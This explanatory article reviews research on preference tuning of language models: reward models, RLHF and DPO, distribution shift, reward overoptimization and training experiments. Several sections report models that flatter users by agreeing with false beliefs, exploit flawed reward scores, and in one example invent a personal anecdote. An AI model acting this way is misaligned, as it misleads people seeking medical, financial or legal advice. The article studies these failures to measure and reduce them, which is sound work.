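# Preference-tuned language models that pass narrow tests and fail in medical, financial and legal advice

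## How preference tuning works and what narrow-condition overfitting means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which developers adjust the model towards answers that people, or another model standing in for them, chose over alternatives. Companies now routinely use it to build chatbots, which the public asks about symptoms, savings and contracts. The tuning data may have little in common with these questions, so a model can do well on tests that resemble the data and still give bad advice when the question, the person asking or the standard for a good answer is different.

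### From pretraining to preference tuning

Developers first pretrain a network, which starts with random settings, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of documents. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model gets most of its information about drugs, tax and case law at this stage, but a pretrained model only continues text and is a poor adviser. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers written by experts or by a stronger model.

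Good example answers are expensive, and an open question may have many acceptable answers. Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing the ideal one. Zeng and colleagues note that preference data usually cost less than example answers, and that models trained by imitation alone perform worse than those that go through a preference stage afterwards.

Suppose a woman writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The fine-tuned model produces two answers, and a rater picks answer A over answer B. Answer A warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and tells her to speak to a pharmacist or doctor first. Answer B is shorter and friendlier, and says that a low dose with food suits most adults.

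That choice, with many thousands like it, trains a reward model, which gives any answer *y* to a question *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

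The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A high score does not show that an answer is safe, and the data record the better of two dangerous answers in the same form as the better of two sound ones. The data also omit the rater's reasons. Zhao gives the example of a medical prompt where the chosen answer is cautious and the rejected one is shorter but omits a critical caveat. The label does not record how much the rater valued caution against brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. The reward model has to infer this from other pairs, which do not contain enough information to determine it outside the range they cover.

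In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores then train the language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting point, usually the fine-tuned model, so that training maximizes

average score − (1/λ) × distance from the starting model

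The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The symbol λ stands for optimization pressure: the larger it is, the more strongly tuning favours high scores over the starting model's habits. (Many papers write β for 1/λ.) For a single question the ideal solution has a simple form:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(λ *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

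*p*₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer, *p* is the tuned model's, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gives answer B four times as often as answer A, and A's score is one point higher, tuning at λ = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7. A then makes up 40% of the cases where the model gives either A or B. At λ = 3, it makes up 83%. If the reward model had wrongly scored B one point higher instead, tuning would multiply the odds in favour of B by the same factor. Real training only approximates this solution, because there are too many possible answers to list.

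The penalty keeps the model's answers fluent, varied and similar to those the reward model was trained on. A separate body of theory covers what happens when a model is optimized more strongly for a flawed score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model by rearranging the last formula. It replaces the difference between two answers' scores with the change that tuning has made in the log-odds between them, divided by λ. Training puts that quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

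### Four ways in which conditions change

A good test score predicts good results in use when the test examples and the later questions come from the same distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which a model is tuned or tested and those under which it is used. The source conditions are those of the tuning data, and the target conditions are the different ones under which people then test or use the model. Zhao writes the target error as the source error plus a term for the change in conditions, and proves that no method can guarantee a small target error without an assumption connecting the source and target conditions. If the source data contain nothing about a type of case, a model can answer every source example correctly and still give arbitrary answers on that type of case.

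For advice, it helps to distinguish four kinds of change. The simplest is a change in the questions, as when a model tuned on questions about adult doses is asked about a toddler with kidney disease. Statisticians call this covariate shift when, as here, the medical rules that determine the right answer stay the same.

A less obvious change is in the answers, which can shift even when the users, their questions and the standard stay the same. For instance, raters may have compared short, plain answers about mortgages, while the tuned model now writes long, confident ones unlike any they scored. Tuning itself causes this shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model learns from the fine-tuned model's answers, then scores a model that moves further from them as training continues. *Generalisation of RLHF under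 Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a mathematical bound on error that separates this mismatch from the error caused by having too few prompts or sampled answers. By that analysis, more relevant preference pairs can improve the reward model's fit to its training data, while pairs closer to what the tuned model now writes can reduce the mismatch.

Users may also differ from the raters whose preferences trained the model. For example, raters with steady salaries may have preferred a brisk answer in favour of shares, while the person now asking is a widow who lives on her savings. Even among the original raters, a single score represents such differences poorly. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that when raters belong to several hidden types, choices between pairs of answers cannot reveal the mix of preferences, and rankings of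 three or more answers are necessary.

Finally, the standard for a good answer may change. For example, raters might prefer the clearer account of a tenant's rights, while the tenant's lawyer needs to know whether the statute it cites is still in force. The rule that connects a question to its right answer has then changed, which Zhao calls concept shift. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) gives some evidence that reward models are vulnerable to such changes. It found that strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones could appear successful on the dataset they were trained on but fail to transfer to other preference datasets. Those datasets can differ in their questions as well as their standards, so the result does not isolate the effect of a changed standard.

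Several of these changes tend to occur together, but distinguishing them helps in choosing a remedy. For example, a wider range of questions in the tuning data does little good if raters keep rewarding the wrong thing.

### Narrow-condition overfitting and its look-alikes

Narrow-condition overfitting means that a model performs well on new examples from the conditions it was tuned on, but markedly worse when those conditions change. A held-out test cannot detect this because its examples, though kept out of training, come from the same source as the tuning data and share its raters, standard and kinds of question.

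The generalization gap measures the loss:

generalization gap = score under source conditions − score under target conditions

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, use this definition with win rates as the scores. A win rate is the percentage of comparisons, ties aside, in which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a human-written reference. A model with a win rate of 80% under source conditions and 55% under target conditions has a gap of 25 points, and a negative gap means that it did better on the unfamiliar material. (Learning theory also uses the phrase for the difference between results on the training examples and results on fresh examples from the same source, which is another quantity.)

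Memorization differs from narrow-condition overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that has only stored its training examples fails on unseen examples from the same source, so a held-out test exposes the problem. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) re-examined the common belief that supervised fine-tuning makes models memorize. It found that on its decision-making benchmarks, most of the effect came from training with one fixed wording of the instructions. Models trained with varied wordings could handle changed instructions. The apparent memorization was largely overfitting to one condition, though the paper studied supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning.

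Missing knowledge can also produce the same wrong answer. A model whose training ended before a drug was approved cannot warn about that drug, however it is tuned. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that missing knowledge cannot explain. The researchers gave a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They first fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of two response patterns. In one, it answered correctly under label A and refused under label B; in the other, it did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, to questions with label A only. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On the same questions under label B, it fell from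 40% to zero.

The model could still answer those questions, since it did so whenever the other label came before them. Training had changed which pattern of response it produced. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same general pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the artificial labels with two different question sets. But they created the failure deliberately, and they say it may not closely resemble failures that arise naturally. They also rewarded correctness rather than human preference. The experiment shows that a model can lose an ability under one condition and keep it under another, but not how often preference tuning does this to advice.

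Deliberate misuse is easier to distinguish from narrow-condition overfitting, which harms people who ask ordinary questions in good faith. Someone who disguises a request to get a recipe for poison is trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

### A test of cause

A tuned model may do worse under target conditions than source conditions for reasons other than preference tuning. The target material may be harder, or the model may have been weak there from the start. Establishing whether tuning caused the gap requires measuring the same model before and after preference tuning, under both source and target conditions. The invented scores below show why all four measurements are necessary.

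| | Source score | Target score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| After, if the gain carries over | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| After, if the gain stays in the source conditions | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| After, if tuning damages the target conditions | 80 | 40 | 40 |

If the gain carries over in full, the remaining ten-point gap was there before preference tuning, so the tuning did not cause it. If the gap widens while the target score stays the same, the improvement did not carry over. Advice under the new conditions is no worse than before, but a developer who looks only at the source score will expect it to be better. A fall in the target score is the clearest sign of harm. Both the gap and the target score need to be reported, because the gap can also widen when advice improves under both sets of conditions but improves more under the source conditions.

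Testing a model before tuning shows which differences in performance already existed. Before Karouzos and colleagues did any tuning of their own, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was already 29 points lower on news articles than on posts from the discussion site Reddit. A study that tested only a tuned version might have attributed the whole difference to tuning.

The effect of preference tuning is usually best measured against the model after supervised fine-tuning, since a comparison with the raw pretrained model would mix the effects of the two stages. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a stage-by-stage comparison. Facts that the model never learned lower its scores both before and after tuning, so they have little effect on the difference between them. Flaws in the scoring may still distort that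 difference. If the judge favours long answers and tuning makes answers longer, scores will rise after tuning even if the advice is no better.

Most researchers who study released chatbots cannot run this test because companies usually don't share the version from before preference tuning. An older chatbot from the same company can't replace it, since too much else differs between the two. The released chatbot also reflects other kinds of training, hidden instructions and often a search tool. Researchers who start from openly available models can do the tuning themselves and take all four measurements, but these models are often much smaller than the ones the public consults. Those in the study by Karouzos and colleagues had seven or eight billion parameters. Tests of released chatbots can show that advice gets worse when a patient, a client or a question changes, but not that preference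 tuning is the reason.

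## What theory says about optimizing a learned preference

Developers commonly test a reward model on pairs of answers held out from training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. A high rate does not guarantee that the tuned model will behave well. The held-out pairs contain each kind of answer about as often as the starting model writes it, whereas tuning favours the answers with the highest scores, including any that score high by mistake.

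### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose answers to a question have a true quality between 0 and 1. The starting model gives an ordinary answer, worth 0.5, 999 times out of 1,000 and a harmful answer, worth 0, the remaining time. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the harmful one a 1. If a developer tests the reward model on 100 pairs of answers drawn from the starting model, there is an 82% chance that none contains the harmful answer.

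Tuning multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(0.5λ), because its learned score is half a point higher. At λ = 10 the factor is 148, and the harmful answer makes up 13% of the tuned model's answers. At λ = 20 it makes up 96%, and the average learned score has risen from 0.50 to 0.98 while true quality has fallen from 0.50 to 0.02.

### Measuring overoptimization

Reward overoptimization means optimizing a learned score so far that true quality stops improving or declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these pairs to train smaller reward models and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized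 GPT-3 family language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *R* the gain in gold score. The measurements fitted two formulas:

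best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the methods. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the gold score declined more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

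Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep adding points for length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the learned score cannot easily explain the decline. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for positive noise, so quality improves less than the score suggests, but still improves.

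Their results do suggest that held-out tests have some value. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. But all those models learned from the same gold labels and the same kind of answers, so they probably made similar errors. In their runs, a penalty on distance from the starting model acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

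The experiment also treats the gold model as the truth. A set-up like this cannot detect when human raters give wrong labels by choosing an answer that only looks sound, which is a serious limitation for medical or legal advice.

Overoptimization also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models tuned with DPO and similar methods. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Win rates still declined when training corrected for answer length.

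More preference data allows more optimization, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in their model the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. With *p* = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about a fifth. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed,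 and that labels differ from true quality only through random noise, so it leaves out any bias that the raters share.

### How tuning amplifies agreement

A shared bias of this kind can produce sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unwise). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when preference tuning increases sycophancy.

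Suppose a reward model ranks 95 of 100 held-out pairs correctly. The five it gets wrong are the only ones in which the user stated a false belief, such as that antibiotics cure flu, and in each it scores the agreeing answer above the correcting one. On prompts like these, the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.5 higher than correcting ones. For simplicity, we assume that all agreeing answers to a prompt share one score and all correcting answers share another.

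Tuning reweights the starting model's answers by exp(λ*r*), as in the formula for the ideal solution. At λ = 2, the starting odds of agreement, 3 to 7, are multiplied by exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.7, which raises the agreement rate from 30% to 54%. At λ = 4, the factor is 7.4 and the rate reaches 76%. If a second reward model gets only 85 pairs right but its errors are scattered and do not favour agreement, tuning on its scores leaves the rate at 30%. A developer who chose between the two reward models by held-out accuracy would pick the one that makes the advice more sycophantic.

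The general result drops the assumption of equal scores. Let *A* be 1 when an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 when it does not. For any prompt and any λ,

change in agreement rate = Cov(*A*, exp(λ*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, measures whether agreement and high weights occur together, and *Z* is the average weight. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive. Since *A* is either 0 or 1, the same result reads

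change in agreement rate = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *p* is the starting agreement rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example at λ = 2, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 24 percentage points.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely immune. That holds for moderate score gaps. With a gap of 0.5, a starting rate of 1% rises only to 7% at λ = 4. A large enough gap can overcome a low starting rate, as with the harmful answer that began at one in 1,000.

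Under weak pressure, exp(λ*r*) is close to 1 + λ*r*, so agreement on a prompt rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. The change is roughly λ*p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two averages. At λ = 0.1, the example's rate rises from 30% to about 31%.

Under strong pressure, the average score can mislead because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 3. Agreeing answers then score 0.97 higher on average. With the same starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 49% at λ = 1 but falls to about 10% at λ = 3, because the rare high-scoring corrections dominate. Rare high-scoring agreeing answers can likewise turn a fall in agreement into a rise. A result measured at one level of pressure therefore may not hold at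 another.

Best-of-*N* selection amplifies agreement by a similar rule. The change equals *N* times the covariance between *A* and *U*<sup>*N* − 1</sup>, where *U* is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. The change depends only on how the scores rank. If every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, by however small a margin, the chosen answer agrees unless all *N* candidates are corrections. With a starting rate of 30%, agreement reaches 76% at *N* = 4 and 94% at *N* = 8.

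### From raters' choices to the reward

Optimization can amplify agreement with a false belief only if the reward already favors it. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly and data are unlimited, the gap between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds, across mixed pairs, that a rater picks the agreeing answer. Raters with a mild bias, who pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time, would produce a gap of 0.5.

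Raters can choose agreement most of the time without the learned reward favouring it. Suppose they prefer 95% of the agreeing answers by 60 to 40, but the other 5% would endanger the user, and raters reject those 9,999 times in 10,000. They then pick agreement in 57% of mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.08, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the choices badly, the link between bias and reward is weaker still, and the proof guarantees a positive gap only when the raters' bias exceeds a margin that grows with the error of the fit.

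Raters may reward answers that agree with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes, so balancing the opinions in the data would not remove the bias. Experiments give some evidence that raters prefer such answers, and OpenAI partly blamed users' short-term feedback for the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in it.

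### Tests on public reward models

To measure how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a set of tests that add a user's mistaken view to questions with known answers. Some users suggest a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and others challenge a correct one ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, instructing the model to agree with the user in 64 and correct the user in the other 64. They scored the answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

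The rewards favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40%, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. The share alone does not determine whether agreement rises overall, because that also depends on the size of each score gap and how often the starting model agrees.

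The second test checked whether agreement changed in the predicted direction. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-*N* selection to a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3. As *N* grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it earned a higher reward and fell on the others. Across all prompts, a version of the same model tuned by reinforcement learning agreed with users' errors more often than the supervised fine-tuned version did.

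The best-of-*N* result is good evidence for the mechanism, because the gaps came from answers by a different model. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because instructions to agree or correct also change the tone of an answer. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so part of each gap may reflect style. The comparison with reinforcement learning is based on one pair of models.

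Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents tuning from increasing agreement is (1/λ) log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if agreement would not have risen. They prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned model. The penalty does not remove the starting model's own sycophancy. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.5 at any λ and brings agreement back to the starting level of 30%.

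They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection. In practice, the penalty requires a detector of agreement, including agreement by selective framing, and a way to identify which beliefs are false during training. Optimization may also exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it exploits the reward model's.

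### Reward shift and its correction

A reward model can also go wrong without biased raters, because tuning shifts the answers it has to score. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* limits how far the learned and true rewards can then differ. Averaged over the tuned model's answers, the difference is at most

*C* × √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution)

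*C* equals 1 when each prompt and answer occur together as often with the tuned model as in the training distribution, and it grows as these frequencies diverge. Its square is the average, over the training distribution, of the squared ratio of new to old frequency. In the example of the harmful answer, the root of the squared error is only 0.032, but *C* is about 30 at λ = 20, so their product is 0.96, almost exactly the true difference.

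*C* is at most the product of one factor for the prompts and another for the answers. Suppose medical questions make up 0.1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of what users ask, with the mix otherwise the same. The prompt factor is then 3.3, before tuning has changed any answers. If users ask some type of question that could never appear in the labelled data, *C* is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

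Besides the sampling error mentioned earlier, the full theorem includes an error from clipping, the common practice of capping extreme values when estimating the distance penalty. More samples do not remove the clipping error. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite *C*. Its bound also depends on the reward model's error relative to the true reward, which preference labels do not normally reveal. Because the result is an upper limit, a large *C* means serious error is possible but does not show that it has occurred.

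Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers may not make the reward model accurate on the tuned model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons, training produces the best approximation for the starting model's answers, which is generally not the best one for the tuned model's answers.

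The proposed correction, importance weighting, retrains the reward model on the old pairs but counts some more heavily. For each answer in a pair, the method divides the current model's probability of writing it by the starting model's. The pair's weight is the product of these two ratios. If one answer has become three times as likely and the other half as likely, the pair counts 1.5 times. Retraining after every update would take too much computation, so the method retrains in a few stages. It needs no new labels, and in tests on summarization and chatbot answers it produced better results than standard RLHF and DPO.

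If losses and weights are bounded, the corrected reward model approaches the best available approximation for the current language model's answers as data grow. The error bound increases with the largest weight, so the correction is least dependable when the language model has changed most. The proof also does not guarantee that the language model reaches its best behaviour. Weighting cannot supply a comparison between the harmful answer and an ordinary one if no rater made it, and if raters rewarded agreement, a better fit to their choices preserves that bias.

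Collecting new labels on the current model's answers addresses the shift more directly but costs more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, and training a new reward model for each round, adds *b* × *d* × log *k* to the final gold score.

### DPO with unlimited, correct data

The derivation of DPO assumes that the language model can represent any set of answer probabilities. A real network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so raising the probability of one answer can change the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then make a model worse, even with unlimited preference data that the Bradley–Terry formula describes perfectly. Statisticians call an estimator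 misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of possibilities it can represent.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The model starts with equal probabilities and has a single parameter that raises the first answer's probability as it lowers the second's. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers. Raters correctly prefer the first, so DPO raises its probability, which lowers the second's. If λ = 0.1 and only those comparisons count, the second answer's probability drops from 33% to 30% and the average true reward from 2.00 to 1.97.

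The loss is small because the pressure is weak, which Gopalan and colleagues also assume in their proof. But every label was right, and more labels in the same proportions would not help. DPO chooses the closest match it can represent and gives more weight to pairs that occur more often, so a different mix of comparisons could have moved the model in the right direction. RLHF with the true reward would have raised the average in this example, although real RLHF has only a learned reward. The researchers also propose AuxDPO, a modified method that adds variables to training to absorb the mismatch, and report that it consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. A network with billions of parameters is much more flexible than their example, and the proof does not establish how large the effect is at that scale.

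### Applying the results to a released model

Predicting how tuning changed a released chatbot's tendency to agree requires knowing the starting model's answers to the relevant questions, the scores those answers received, and how strongly the tuning optimized for those scores. Companies usually keep this information private. Even with it, the prediction could be wrong, because the covariance theorem assumes exact optimization of a fixed reward.

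A model's behaviour after preference tuning is not enough to work out how much the tuning changed it. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 76% of users' false beliefs. If the score gap is 0.5, it could have started at 30% and been tuned at λ = 4, or started at 54% and been tuned at λ = 2. It could also have agreed 76% of the time before preference tuning.

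## Training experiments: tuned on one kind of data, tested on another

Researchers who tune a model themselves can test whether preference tuning made it worse by measuring it before and after. Kirk and colleagues did this in 2023 for summarization and instruction following. They found that models tuned with RLHF generalized better to new inputs than models tuned with supervised fine-tuning, particularly when the inputs were far from the training data, but gave much less varied answers. This is some evidence that preference tuning doesn't always make models brittle. Later experiments compared more tuning methods, and their results depended heavily on the method, the model and the task.

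### Five methods on the same data

Karouzos and colleagues tuned the pretrained versions of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, so that no earlier preference tuning could affect the results. In their main experiment, the source material was Reddit posts with short summaries, and the target was CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The preference data was about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had compared.

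The experiments compared DPO with four other methods. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the chosen answer and, in the same step, lowers the odds of the rejected one. DPO, KTO and ORPO all learn from a fixed set of answers.

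The other two use reinforcement learning, so they learn from new answers that the model writes during training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that early RLHF systems used. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so the best answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others have about −0.6 each. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

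GPT-5-nano judged each tuned model's summary against the human-written one to produce the win rates. The researchers randomized the order of the two summaries because automated judges can favour whichever comes first.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

The table gives the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on Reddit summaries, then trained each preference-tuned version from that fine-tuned model using only Reddit preferences. The last column compares each version's news score with the fine-tuned model's.

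| Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit (source) | News (target) | Gap | Change on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | |
| then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | +22.02 |
| then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | +15.03 |
| then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | −0.77 |
| then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | +23.62 |
| then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | +22.71 |

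DPO has the largest gap, more than eight times GRPO's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it mainly to overfitting to cues specific to the source material. But 23.50 points of the gap existed before DPO began, and DPO raised the news score by 22 points, nearly three-quarters as much as it raised the Reddit score.

DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within two points of each other on news. Their gaps between Reddit and news differ by as much as 47 points, almost entirely because their Reddit scores differ. On these figures, someone who needed news summaries would have little reason to prefer one of the three. But a developer who tested only on Reddit would have expected a 90% win rate from the DPO model and got 58% on news.

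PPO's negative gap is also partly a failure, because training on Reddit preferences lowered its Reddit score by 15 points, to slightly below the pretrained model's. DPO learned from the same preferences and scored 90% with the same judge, so the labels alone cannot explain the drop. The reward model or the reinforcement learning is the more likely cause.

Two gaps that appear side by side in the paper's text are easy to misread because they come from different setups. KTO's gap of 38.00 comes from tuning the pretrained model directly, while DPO's gap of 31.78 comes from tuning after supervised fine-tuning. Without supervised fine-tuning, DPO's gap was 46.88, but DPO still raised the news score from 15.96 to 38.29, about the same gain as with it.

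The ranking of the methods changed with OLMo-3-7B. After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, OLMo scored 43.09 on Reddit and 39.04 on news. DPO barely improved the model, which scored 40.74 on Reddit and 41.70 on news, a gap of less than one point. ORPO, which had not improved Llama, raised OLMo's scores to 67.27 on Reddit and 54.00 on news. Its news score was the best of the five, but its gap of 13.27 points was also the largest. GRPO's gap was 8.30 points.

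These differences make it hard to recommend a method for its ability to generalize. Each method also ran at its own fixed strength setting, so some probably changed the model more than others. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the method with that of optimization pressure.

The best tuning method may also depend on which quality matters, and a single win rate can hide the trade-offs. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO using a judge model that they validated with human studies. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO did best on safety, and PPO best balanced brevity with volunteering useful information.

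### From engineering questions to cooking questions

Giving advice is more like answering questions than summarizing news. For their second test, Karouzos and colleagues used questions and answers from two Reddit forums, AskEngineers and AskCulinary. They tuned the models on preferences between answers to engineering questions, then tested them on cooking questions. The reference answer in each comparison was the one forum users had preferred.

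The gaps were small. For Llama, tuned on engineering data in both stages, they ranged from −7.11 points with GRPO to 2.08 with KTO, with DPO at −0.72. The researchers conclude that this change of subject has little effect on helpfulness, perhaps because qualities such as clarity and directness suit both forums.

DPO barely changed the scores, though. Llama's win rate on engineering questions was 60.74 after supervised fine-tuning and 60.73 after DPO, and its cooking score rose by only 1.37 points. The near-zero gap therefore does not show that a larger improvement would carry over.

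OLMo's scores fell on average after preference tuning, which the gaps alone do not show. Karouzos and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions of OLMo, one trained on engineering answers, one on cooking answers and one on both. They then applied the five methods to each version using engineering preferences. Compared with the versions they started from, the tuned models scored lower on cooking in all 15 cases, by an average of 7.7 points, and lower on engineering by an average of 3.1 points. For example, the version fine-tuned on engineering answers scored 64.35 on cooking before DPO and 57.53 after, while its engineering score fell by only about one point.

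This is evidence that preference tuning caused worse performance under target conditions. It is weaker evidence of narrow-condition overfitting, since most of the tuned models did not improve on engineering questions either. The harm also depended on the model. For Llama, the cooking score rose in six of the same 15 comparisons and fell in nine, with an average fall of about one point. Some of these differences may be noise from the judge or from a particular training run.

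The judge may also have missed another kind of error. One cooking question was why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The pretrained Llama's answer was that they flavour the gravy. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO on engineering data, its answer was that the vegetables soak up fat, keep the bottom of the meat from burning and prevent smoke and fires. The answer also included a claim to have once caught an oven fire early. Karouzos and colleagues report that the judge counted answers in both styles as helpful, and they warn that win rates may overrate coherence and confidence.

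The standard judging prompt asked only which answer was more helpful. A second version asked whether the information was accurate and whether the answer suited a professional cook. The equivalent for a medical chatbot would be asking whether an answer about an adult's medicine was clear and whether it was suitable for a child.

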